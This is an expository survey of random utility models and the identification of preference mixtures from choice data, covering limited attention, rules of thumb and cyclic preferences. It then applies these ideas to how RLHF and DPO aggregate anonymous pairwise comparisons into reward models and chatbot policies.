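Weaker assumptions than these can also be useful. If the canteens assume only that customers who prefer apples to bananas are at least as likely as other customers to prefer cherries to dates, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.5. They could then pack apples with cherries for at least a quarter of their customers without deciding whether the two preferences always go together.

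## Mixtures of decision rules instead of preferences

The mixtures so far assume that everyone picks the best available option according to a ranking, but people also overlook options, act out of habit and follow rules of thumb. *Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025) fits mixtures of rankings to choice data and lets the weights reflect inattention, inertia and the analyst's own uncertainty, since the data often can't distinguish these. This may do little harm in forecasting, and the paper's mixtures predicted choices better than multinomial logit, but it matters more if someone interprets the rankings as people's preferences.

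### Adding rules of thumb

Stoye points out that the convex-hull argument from the section on the McFadden–Richter axiom works for any finite list of choice types, whether the list is stricter or more lenient than utility maximization. Including a rule of thumb in the list adds a column to the matrix of types.

For example, suppose a café sells small (s), medium (m) and large (l) coffees. Some customers avoid the extreme, taking a medium when there are three sizes and the smaller cup when there are two. The table compares their choices with those of three rankings:

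| Menu | Avoids the extreme | l, m, s | m, s, l | l, s, m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s, m, l | m | l | m | l |
| s, m | s | m | m | s |
| m, l | m | l | m | l |
| s, l | s | l | s | l |

No ranking produces the first column, because these customers choose a small over a medium but switch to the medium when the café adds a large. If everyone did this, the data would violate regularity. But suppose half of the customers avoid the extreme and half have the ranking l, m, s. Choices from each menu then split evenly between two sizes, exactly as they would if half of the customers followed each of the last two columns. The data therefore pass any test of random utility. With three options, complete data fit only one mixture of rankings, and here that mixture consists of the rankings in the last two columns, which none of the customers have.

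With three options there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 choice types, only six of which are rankings. A model that allows all 24 can fit any choice probabilities, since we can draw the choice from each menu independently. It also has 23 free weights, while the data contain only five free probabilities.

Some rules of thumb don't need a new column because they produce the same choices as a preference ranking. Suppose a canteen customer looks at apples, bananas and cherries in that order and takes the first fruit that is good enough, or the last one if none is. If only bananas and cherries are good enough, this customer makes the same choices as someone with the ranking b, c, a. Bananas rank above cherries only because the customer looks at them first, and the customer might enjoy cherries far more.

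### One shared ranking with limited attention

Now suppose a canteen sells only apples (a) and bananas (b), and customers can also go without fruit (o). Everyone has the ranking a, b, o. On each visit, however, a customer notices each available fruit with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and takes the best fruit they notice. The set of options a person notices is called their consideration set. When both fruits are there, half of the customers notice apples and take them, a quarter notice only bananas, and a quarter notice neither:

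| Menu | Apples | Bananas | No fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, o | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| a, o | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| b, o | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This example comes from Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, who show that a population of fully attentive customers produces the same table if a quarter hold each of these rankings:

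- a, b, o
- a, o, b
- b, o, a
- o, a, b

Two of the four rankings start with apples, one with bananas and one with "no fruit", which gives the first row. Two rank apples above "no fruit" and two rank bananas above it, which gives the other rows. Each ranking corresponds to one of the four possible consideration sets, with every overlooked fruit moved below "no fruit".

The two accounts differ on what people value. In the first, everyone prefers apples to bananas and either fruit to none. In the second, a quarter of customers prefer bananas to apples, and half would rather go without than eat an apple. If the canteen made sure everyone noticed both fruits, all customers would take apples under the first account, and nothing would change under the second.

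Reporting a range, as in partial identification, doesn't solve this. The apples' share is the same with and without bananas, so under random utility nobody can have the ranking b, a, o. The quarter of customers who take bananas from the full menu must therefore have the ranking b, o, a. In every mixture of rankings that fits the data, between 50% and 75% of customers prefer apples to bananas, but the true figure is 100%.

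We can get the same table even if everyone has the opposite ranking and prefers bananas to apples. Suppose that when both fruits are available, half of the customers notice only apples, a quarter notice only bananas and a quarter notice neither. Suppose also that when only one fruit is available, half of the customers notice it.

### Assumptions about attention

If attention can follow any pattern, the model can fit any choice probabilities with any mixture of rankings. Aguiar and colleagues prove this by supposing that each person notices exactly one option, which on menu A is x with probability P_A(x). People then choose the option they notice whatever their ranking, so they choose x from A with probability P_A(x) under every mixture. We can therefore learn about preferences from choice data only if we restrict how attention can vary.

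Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume one ranking and, for each option, a fixed probability of noticing it, independent of the others. Choice probabilities then determine the ranking and the attention probabilities. In the canteen, apples must rank higher than bananas, because removing apples doubles the bananas' share while removing bananas leaves the apples' share unchanged.

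The random attention model of Cattaneo, Ma, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2020) makes a weaker assumption, monotonic attention, which means that removing an option from a menu never reduces the probability of considering any particular set of the remaining options. Suppose the apples' share falls when bananas are removed. Consideration sets without bananas have not become less likely, so the lost choices must have come from people who considered both fruits and chose apples. The fall therefore reveals a preference for apples over bananas. Such a fall is impossible under random utility, but in this model it is the only direct evidence of preferences. The canteen's shares satisfy regularity, so in this model they reveal nothing about preferences between apples and bananas.

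Both of these models have a single ranking. Aguiar and colleagues let rankings vary too, and give each possible consideration set D a weight η(D). In the logit attention model, the probability of considering D on menu A is η(D) divided by the total weight of all the sets that A contains, including the empty set. They assume that people take the default option, such as no fruit, only if they notice nothing else, and that attention is independent of preferences. The default's shares then determine the weights, and we can work out preferences in the canteen as follows:

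1. With both fruits on the menu, the no-fruit share equals the weight of the empty set, so this weight is 1/4.
2. With only apples, the no-fruit share is 1/2, so the set {a} must weigh as much as the empty set. The same is true of {b}, which leaves 1/4 for {a, b}.
3. Half of the customers take apples from the full menu. A quarter of all customers notice only apples, so the rest of this half must have noticed both fruits. They make up everyone who noticed both, so everyone prefers apples to bananas.

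Aguiar and colleagues prove that if some people consider the whole menu, this method recovers as much about preferences as complete data would with full attention, so it still could not distinguish Fishburn's two canteens. The method also assumes that every choice of "no fruit" is due to inattention. If the customers were fully attentive and held the four rankings above, it would give the false result that they all prefer apples to bananas.

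Attention and preferences may not be independent either, since people who dislike bananas may stop looking for them. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) allows for this dependence, but only partially recovers the distribution of preferences.

### An experiment with arithmetic

Aguiar and colleagues tested these models on 2,135 people in the United States, who made 12,297 choices online. The options were five lotteries and a default of 12 tokens for certain. The experiment used every menu that combined the default with one or more lotteries. Participants faced each of their menus three times. The lottery prizes appeared as plain numbers once, and the other two times participants had to work out each prize by adding and subtracting three or five numbers. The default never required arithmetic.

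The table gives the p-values from a version of Kitamura and Stoye's test. The tests of logit attention also require everyone to maximize expected utility.

| Data or hypothesis | Random utility | Logit attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain numbers | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Three-number sums | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Five-number sums | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All choices pooled | 0.004 | 0.26 |
| Same preferences at all three levels | below 0.002 | 0.66 |

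The data do not reject random utility at the 5% level at any single level of difficulty, but only if people's preferences among the same lotteries can change with the difficulty of the arithmetic. A researcher who saw only the hardest version would have had no reason to doubt the model, and could have mistaken reluctance to do sums for a preference for safe payments. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, also rejects random utility but not logit attention.

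However, logit attention is flexible enough to match every menu's default share exactly whenever the attention weights implied by those shares are positive. Five lotteries have 32 possible consideration sets, so the model has 31 free weights, one for each menu's default share.

According to the logit attention estimates, 91% of people facing the full menu considered all five lotteries when the prizes were plain numbers, compared with 62% for three-number sums and 21% for five-number sums. The estimated share who missed their favourite lottery was 4%, 17% and 24% respectively. Aguiar and colleagues count this as a loss of welfare. But people who skipped the sums saved effort, and for small prizes they may have preferred to do so.

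### Households with cyclic preferences

Another way to extend the list of types is to drop transitivity. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, by Wilfried Youmbi, gives an example of a household that buys three goods:

| Year | Prices | Quantities bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 3 | 7, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 7, 3 |

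The household spends 30 each year. In year 1 it could have bought the year 2 bundle for 26, in year 2 the year 3 bundle for 26, and in year 3 the year 1 bundle for 26. Its choices therefore imply that it prefers each bundle to the next, in a cycle. The choices in any two years are consistent with each other, because the reverse purchase would have cost 32, which is over its budget.

Youmbi's model allows households with cyclic choices and excludes only those whose choices from two budgets contradict each other. In Kitamura and Stoye's example with three goods and three budgets, it allows the two cyclic types in addition to the 25 rational ones. With only two goods, it is equivalent to the random utility model.

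Youmbi tested both models on the British household survey, using 19 blocks of seven years with three goods and 20 blocks of six years with five goods. Random utility had a p-value below 0.05 in five of the 39 tests:

| Years | Goods | Rational types | Types without transitivity | p-value, random utility | p-value, without transitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986–92 | 3 | 333 | 1,680 | 0.011 | 0.297 |
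| 1987–93 | 3 | 6,780 | 91,625 | 0.007 | 0.348 |
| 1988–94 | 3 | 17,446 | 341,579 | 0.005 | 0.350 |
| 1987–92 | 5 | 435 | 2,991 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1988–93 | 5 | 12,486 | 263,485 | 0.002 | 0.842 |

Youmbi concludes that the data contradict random utility and support the model without transitivity. Kitamura and Stoye had found no p-value below 0.13 in the same survey. Both studies use the same kind of test, but their samples differ. Youmbi included single people as well as couples, which gave 46,391 observations instead of 26,341. This changes median spending, which affects where the budgets cross and therefore which types are possible. For 1975–81 with three goods, Youmbi's matrix has 3,666 rational types and Kitamura and Stoye's has 6,409. With five goods, Youmbi also used blocks of six years instead of seven.

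The evidence against random utility is fairly weak. Youmbi corrected for the number of tests by multiplying each p-value by the number of blocks with the same number of goods. After this correction, only two blocks remain significant, 1988–93 at the 5% level and 1988–94 at the 10% level. Correcting for all 39 tests together would raise the lowest p-value from 0.002 to 0.078. This correction is conservative because the blocks overlap, but the overlap also makes the five low p-values closer to one finding about the years around 1990 than to five separate findings.

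Even a clear rejection of random utility would not prove that households have cyclic preferences, because a change in the proportions of single people and couples over the years could also cause it. The model without transitivity could fit some of this change, because it has about 20 times as many types as random utility in the largest blocks. It also includes every rational type, so it can never fit worse than random utility.

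### Recovering preferences from a longer list

A longer list of types fits more data but makes the weights harder to identify. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Yusufcan Masatlioglu restore uniqueness by fixing an order of the options and lining up the types so that, on every menu, each type chooses the same option as the type before it or a later one. Single-crossing rankings have the same property, but here the types need not follow rankings. Any choice probabilities then fit exactly one such mixture, because each menu's shares determine where in the line the choice changes.

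If we apply this to the canteen with the order apples, bananas, no fruit, the first half of the line takes apples whenever they are there and otherwise bananas. The last quarter never takes fruit. The quarter in between takes bananas when both fruits are there, but nothing when there is only one. No ranking can explain this middle group's choices. The method gives a unique answer, but it differs from both the shared ranking with limited attention and the mixture of four rankings.

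Data that follow the same people across several menus can help. In *Mixture Choice Data*, Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues use the joint distribution of choices from these menus, which shows how often people make each combination of choices. They prove that suitable data of this kind identify preferences and other aspects of cognition together. In the canteen, if customers have the four rankings, those who take bananas from the full menu will never take apples when bananas run out. If customers share one ranking and their attention varies from visit to visit, half of them will switch to apples. But following customers from menu to menu can't distinguish one who always overlooks apples from one who likes them less than no fruit, because both make the same choices.

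Evidence other than the choices themselves can separate the two explanations. If eye tracking showed which fruits each customer noticed, we could look only at those who noticed both apples and bananas. They would all take apples if everyone shared the ranking a, b, o, but a quarter of them would take bananas if the customers had the four rankings. Abaluck and Adams (2017) explain in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* that earlier studies relied on such records or on a variable that affects only attention or only utility. An advertisement might be such a variable if it makes people notice a product without making them like it more.

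Abaluck and Adams show that asymmetric responses to changes in the options can replace this evidence. In standard models with full attention, a small rise in the price of apples changes demand for bananas as much as an equal rise in the price of bananas changes demand for apples. If a price change also affects which fruits people notice, the two responses can differ, and the difference helps to identify attention. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2020) gives conditions under which choices between risky options identify both risk aversion and attention, including some cases where attention depends on preferences.

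These methods still need assumptions, but researchers can sometimes check them. For instance, they could show the advertisement to people who already know about the product and see whether it changes their choices.

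## Learning a population's values from pooled comparisons

AI developers face the same problem when they train chatbots on the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer pools everyone's answers, often without recording who gave which, and fits a single reward model that scores each response. The fitted scores are usually those that make the observed answers most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is then implicit in how much training raises or lowers its probability.

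If the comparisons are anonymous, even an unlimited number of them reveals only the share that favor one response over the other in each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists among its open questions when such data can identify what a varied population wants.

### What the shares leave open

Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a prompt, and consider two populations:

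| Population | Half of the people | The other half | Everyone's second choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | a, b, c | c, b, a | b |
| Second | b, a, c | c, a, b | a |

In both populations, people split evenly on every pair of responses. In the first, b would be a reasonable compromise. In the second, half of the people think b is the worst response, and the compromise is a. A developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell which population they came from, because three responses give only three pairwise shares, while a mixture of the six rankings has five free weights. The triangle inequalities can show that no mixture fits a set of shares, but they don't help to choose between mixtures that do fit.

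Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer b to a by 3 units. On average, b is better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units. If instead the 60% prefer a by 3 units and the 40% prefer b by 1 unit, a is better by 1.4 units on average. The comparisons split 60–40 in both cases, as long as people always pick the response they prefer.

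*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary company that asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms low-income students, who need the information to work out how to pay for college.

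An even split in pooled comparisons can mean either that people disagree or that everyone is unsure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) works out which hidden explanations are consistent with a given set of choice shares.

### What the reward model learns

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, without which the score of a response that always wins would grow without limit.

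The result holds without the penalty because the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal to its observed win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so its observed win rate must be higher too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with the penalty, the observed win rate equals the predicted one plus a fixed multiple of the score, so the order stays the same.

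The response that wins every majority vote does not always have the highest Borda score. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c, and 40% rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others, so a is the Condorcet winner. But a has a Borda score of 0.6, while b has (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, because everyone prefers b to c. The reward model therefore ranks b highest. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up with the Borda rule this way without meaning to choose a voting rule.

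If c had not been among the responses, a would have won with 60%. The result thus depends on which responses the developer includes and how often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same is true of DPO. DPO ranks responses by their average share of wins against the responses the developer sampled, so comparisons against common responses count for more. In one of the paper's examples, with two equally large groups of users, raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher. Collecting more data with the same frequencies does not remove this dependence.

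Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could matter, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each group's rewards for the possible answers, then looked for sampling frequencies that would change the Borda order. They found such frequencies for 306 questions, and for 136 of those the top answer could change. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the order. These figures rely on a Luce-type model to turn survey answers into rewards, so they are only a rough guide to real training data.

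Near-copies of a response have a similar effect, because each copy counts as another opponent. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. In their test, which used language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the scores much less than under standard training.

### Why the average reward is out of reach

People sometimes make inconsistent choices. If they do so more often when two responses are close in reward, the shares contain some information about strength of preference, and the scores might at least approximate the population's average reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a person who picks a over b 60% of the time has a reward difference of 0.41, and one who picks a 90% of the time has a difference of 2.2.

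Procaccia and colleagues prove that this is not enough, even with unlimited data on just two people and two responses. Suppose the pooled share for response a is 60%. Both people might pick it 60% of the time, which gives an average difference of 0.41. Or one might pick it 99.99% of the time and the other 20.01%, which gives differences of 9.21 and −1.39 and an average of 3.91. The average grows without limit as the first person's probability approaches 1 and the second's adjusts to keep the pooled share at 60%. Any algorithm that uses only the pooled share must give the same answer in every case, so its error can be arbitrarily large.

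Shirali and colleagues show that one can't even learn which response has the higher average reward. Their result covers any model in which the probability of picking a response varies continuously with the difference in reward. For instance, if everyone picks a over b 52.2% of the time, a is better on average by 0.09. But the overall share is also 52.2% if 80% of people pick a 65% of the time and the other 20% pick a 1% of the time, and then b is better on average by 0.42, because the smaller group has a much stronger preference.

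A developer may still learn more under stronger assumptions. Procaccia and colleagues note that a mixture of Bradley–Terry groups can be identifiable if there are enough options, but the developer must then assume a particular number of groups, each following the Bradley–Terry model. Extra data can also help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), for example, uses response times to estimate the average preference from anonymous choices.

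The gap between Borda scores and average reward can favour responses that nobody likes very much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups judging summaries:

| Summary | First group's reward | Second group's reward | Third group's reward | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but both RLHF and DPO rank it first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the other summaries. In each pairing, two of the three groups slightly prefer it.

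Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. The method detected the conflict between the two standards without data on which annotators had used which. Penalizing responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A developer can use the spread of scores to detect disagreement, but a separate range for each response doesn't show which scores belong to the same people. The developer therefore cannot tell from these ranges which of the two populations at the start gave the comparisons.

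### Responses in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead want a chatbot to give each response about as often as people rank it first. If 51% of people prefer a to b, RLHF without a penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour trains it to give a every time. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which is meant to find a way of responding that no other would beat on average, does the same.

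The difficulty is that pairwise shares don't reveal how many people rank each response first. Suppose two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. Each of these populations consists of three equally large groups and fits the shares:

| Rankings, best to worst | a first | b first | c first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c; b, a, c; c, a, b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
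| a, b, c; a, b, c; c, b, a | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| a, b, c; a, c, b; b, c, a | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues use the first two to prove that no method based on pairwise shares can always match the first choices exactly. The third shows that b and c could each be the favourite of one third of the people or of nobody.

The shares do give an upper limit. Anyone who ranks response i first prefers it to every other response, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its worst result in any pairwise comparison:

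u_i = the minimum of P(i over j), over all other responses j.

In the example, the limits are 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, and each is reached in one of the populations. With more responses, the limits may be looser than necessary because they ignore some of the restrictions that consistent rankings impose, but they are much easier to compute than the exact range.

Kim and colleagues then give each response a probability proportional to its limit:

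π(i) = u_i divided by the sum of all the limits.

Here the limits add up to 4/3, so the chatbot gives response a half of the time and b and c a quarter of the time each. We measure proportionality by the lowest ratio of a response's probability to the share of people who rank it first. A value of 1 is perfectly proportional, and 0 means the chatbot never gives some group's favourite response. Since no first-choice share exceeds its limit, the lowest ratio is always at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits. In the example this bound is 3/4, whichever population is the true one.

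No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose there are M responses and every pair splits evenly. The data then don't favour any response, so the safest policy chooses each with probability 1/M. But even splits are also possible when half of the people rank one response first and the other half rank it last. For that response the ratio is 1/M divided by 1/2, or 2/M, which is 0.2 with ten responses and 0.02 with a hundred.

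Kim and colleagues' policy always achieves at least this ratio of 2/M. For any two responses i and j, the limits u_i and u_j sum to at most 1, because the share of people who prefer i to j and the share who prefer j to i add up to 1. Averaging this inequality over all pairs shows that the M limits sum to at most M/2, so the guaranteed ratio is at least 2/M.

The policy also reduces what people gain by lying. In another of their examples, 30% of people rank the responses a, b, c, 45% rank them b, a, c, and 25% rank them c, a, b. The Borda scores of a and b are 0.65 and 0.6, so RLHF picks a. If the 45% pretend to rank a last, a's score falls to 0.425 and RLHF switches entirely to b. Under the proportional policy, the same lie only raises the probability of b from 36% to 45%.

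Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 60% of people prefer a to b, a Condorcet rule always chooses a, while a proportional rule must sometimes choose b. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter β, which is zero for the proportional policy. As β increases, the policy puts more of its probability on the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

They first tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, using 100,000 simulated comparisons in each of 50 runs. The win rate is how often people prefer the method's choice to a random film:

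| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional policy, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional policy, very large β | 0.778 | 0 |

The proportionality of 0.487 is well above the worst-case value of 0.1 for 20 films, so real preferences were easier to work with than evenly split ones. But achieving this proportionality greatly reduced the policy's win rate.

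Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colors. The other two used 52,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 wrote responses for two groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. The groups differed in expertise (schoolchildren and PhD students) in one task and in the style they wanted (friendly and unfriendly) in the other. The win rate here is against the original model.

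| Task | Win rate, β = 0 | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, β = 0 | Proportionality, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colors | 0.616 | 0.857 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.501 | 0.379 |

Proportionality improved in every task, but only slightly in the expertise task. With ten colors, the exact policy would score at least 0.2, so the trained model fell well short of it. In the other two tasks, GPT-4.1 judged which group each response suited, which made the measurements noisier. None of the three tasks involved real people, so they mainly show that one can train a language model this way.

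### Ensembles that match the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted ensemble of reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For each prompt, a calibrated ensemble is therefore a mixture of rankings that fits the pairwise data.

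Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a perfect ensemble, even with one prompt and exact shares. The proof uses the linear ordering polytope, because an algorithm that found these ensembles could also tell which shares are rationalizable.

Approximate calibration requires few reward models. If we allow an average squared error of ε, the number needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are. This is because if we sample k people at random from the population and use one reward model for each, the expected squared error for any pair is at most 1/(4k). So 25 people are enough to reduce the typical error to about ten percentage points.

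A developer would need to know individual people's preferences to build the ensemble this way. Halpern and colleagues instead train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights after each step. They tried this on four datasets with several votes per comparison, using up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B. Ensembles of two to four models usually had smaller errors on new prompts than any single reward model could have, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

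This comparison somewhat favors the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues count only which response a reward model scores higher, so a single model can predict only a 0% or 100% share for each pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts shares in between, which the comparison leaves out. But it still wouldn't provide several coherent points of view, which is the purpose of the ensemble.

Halpern and colleagues say that these points of view need not be those of real groups. They consider it impossible to recover the true distribution of preferences, and aim for any ensemble that matches the votes. The two populations at the start of this section show what can go wrong. Suppose people's real rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, but training produces reward models with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated. If the developer trains one chatbot on each reward model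 and shows users the response that each reward model ranks highest, users will see a and c, even though half of them rank b first and none rank a first.

The identification problem is worse with several prompts. Suppose people are evenly divided about whether medical answers should be blunt or gentle, and about whether political answers should take a side or stay neutral. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the pooled votes don't show which styles go together, just as choice shares didn't distinguish the north canteen from the south. One calibrated ensemble could combine blunt with neutral, and another could combine blunt with taking a side. The training method and the underlying language model will make some combinations more likely than others, but the votes can't show whether those combinations are right.

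Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. This may remove extreme views that exist only because of how training divided up the votes, but it could also remove a real minority that disagrees with most people about most things. In one case covered by their theorem, removing outliers from a perfectly calibrated ensemble could take away up to a quarter of its weight, and the guarantee would then allow a typical error of 25 percentage points.

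### When pairwise shares are enough

Many purposes do not require knowing the mixture. Pairwise shares determine the Borda and Condorcet winners, which is enough for a developer who wants a single widely acceptable response. The Borda winner is often a sensible choice even when it isn't the Condorcet winner. In the example where 60% of people rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, the Condorcet winner is a and the Borda winner is b. Everyone ranks b first or second, while 40% rank a last.

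There are also good reasons to train a single chatbot on a shared standard. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes. Halpern and colleagues think that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often better than reflecting the population's views.

Pooling also loses less information when people mostly agree. In Halpern and colleagues' data, on average 84% of votes on summaries of Reddit posts were with the majority, compared with 63% in MultiPref, a dataset of more general prompts. If 84% of a population holds the majority view on each of two questions, between 68% and 84% must hold both. At 63%, the range widens to between 26% and 63%.

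In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend RLHF against the charge that it ignores majorities. They argue that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, because a second would double the cost. If every pair of responses has exactly one label, each observed share is 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is its number of wins. A response that beats all the others (the Condorcet winner) then has the highest score, so the reward model ranks it first.

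However, the majority for each pair here is a single vote. Suppose 60% of the population prefers a to each of three other responses, and a different person, chosen at random, labels each pair. The chance that a wins all three comparisons is 0.6³, or about 22%. The theorem therefore shows that RLHF matches the labels in the dataset, which may not agree with the majority of the population. In practice, a reward model also learns from other people's labels on similar responses to other prompts, which probably restores some of the averaging that leads to the Borda rule.

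For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule). With enough labels, this method finds the population's Condorcet winner, and in the 60–40 example it would choose a. But it discards the size of each majority, so a developer who wants to know how much people disagree needs to keep the original votes.

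### Goals that need the mixture

A developer who wants a model to give each response in proportion to the share of people who rank it first needs to know that share. Pairwise shares give only a range for it unless there are just two responses or the pairwise shares are extreme. Xiao and colleagues propose a similar goal called group preference matching. They divide people into groups that each fit a Bradley–Terry model, then average the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They define the goal using everyone's full ranking and prove that RLHF does not achieve it.

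Protecting a minority requires knowing whether the same people keep losing. Suppose a chatbot follows the majority on ten questions, each of which splits 60–40. The same 40% could lose every time, or everyone could lose on four questions and win on six. The pooled votes are identical, but the chatbot consistently ignores a minority only in the first case.

A common proposal for protecting minorities is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Knowing the mixture isn't enough to do this, because it requires comparing how well off different people are. Shirali and colleagues point out that choices reveal a person's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards would leave that person's choices unchanged, but it could change who counts as worst off, and therefore which response we should pick. It would not change which response has the highest average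 reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, only averages and other weighted sums avoid this problem.

Personalisation depends on predicting some of a person's preferences from others. For example, a developer would like to know whether a user who asks for blunt medical answers is also likely to want political answers that take a side. As with the ensembles, the developer can't learn this from pooled votes.

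Knowing who gave each label matters for all these goals. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a model in which each person's preferences are a list of numbers. If the developer can weight people's labels differently, RLHF can recover any weighted average of these lists, including one that gives a minority extra weight. If the labels are anonymous, RLHF can recover at most one list, no matter which comparisons the developer collects.

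## Data that distinguish the rival mixtures

A canteen can ask each customer whether they prefer apples or bananas and whether they prefer cherries or dates. If it records each customer's two answers together, it can find out whether its customers are like those in the north or the south of Fishburn's example.

| Answers from one customer | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apples and cherries | 50% | 0% |
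| Apples and dates | 0% | 50% |
| Bananas and cherries | 0% | 50% |
| Bananas and dates | 50% | 0% |

If these are the only two possibilities, the canteen needs to ask only one customer. If any blend of the two is possible, a survey of 1,000 customers estimates the share who answer "apples and cherries" with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Asking a million people each question separately would show only that this share is between zero and a half.

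### Linked choices

Two answers per person are enough to recover any mixture of four options, provided we also know the choice shares on every menu. Those shares leave six numbers free, one for each pair of options that can be the top two. To find the number for a and b, we ask people to choose from the full menu and then between c and d. Those who choose a and then c have the ranking a, b, c, d or else rank a first and c second. The ordinary shares already tell us the size of the second group, so

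weight of a, b, c, d = P(a from the full menu and c from {c, d}) − (P_bcd(c) − P_abcd(c)).

Five more surveys of this kind, with the other pairs, give the rest.

With more options, each person has to answer more questions to identify the mixture. Twelve options have 479 million rankings, but two linked choices give at most about 300 million joint shares, even if we observe every pair of menus. A person with a fixed ranking can reveal all of it in at most 5 well-chosen pairwise choices for four options and 22 for ten. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* reports that Dutta, Masatlioglu and Mu proved in 2026 that a new kind of data, called random binary choice paths, always identifies the mixture.

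If people's preferences have more structure, observing each person's choices from a few menus may be enough to identify the mixture. Lin showed this in 2020 for weighted expected utility with three prizes. Without the assumption that everyone prefers a higher chance of a better prize, choice shares from separate menus do not identify the mixture, but joint choices from three two-lottery menus do. Under expected utility, joint choices add no information because the separate shares already determine the joint ones.

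Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2024), in *Correlated choice*, study data that give the joint probability that x is chosen from menu A and y from menu B. The two choices can come from two people (such as twins deciding how long to stay in education), from one person buying two kinds of goods, or from a population choosing in two successive periods.

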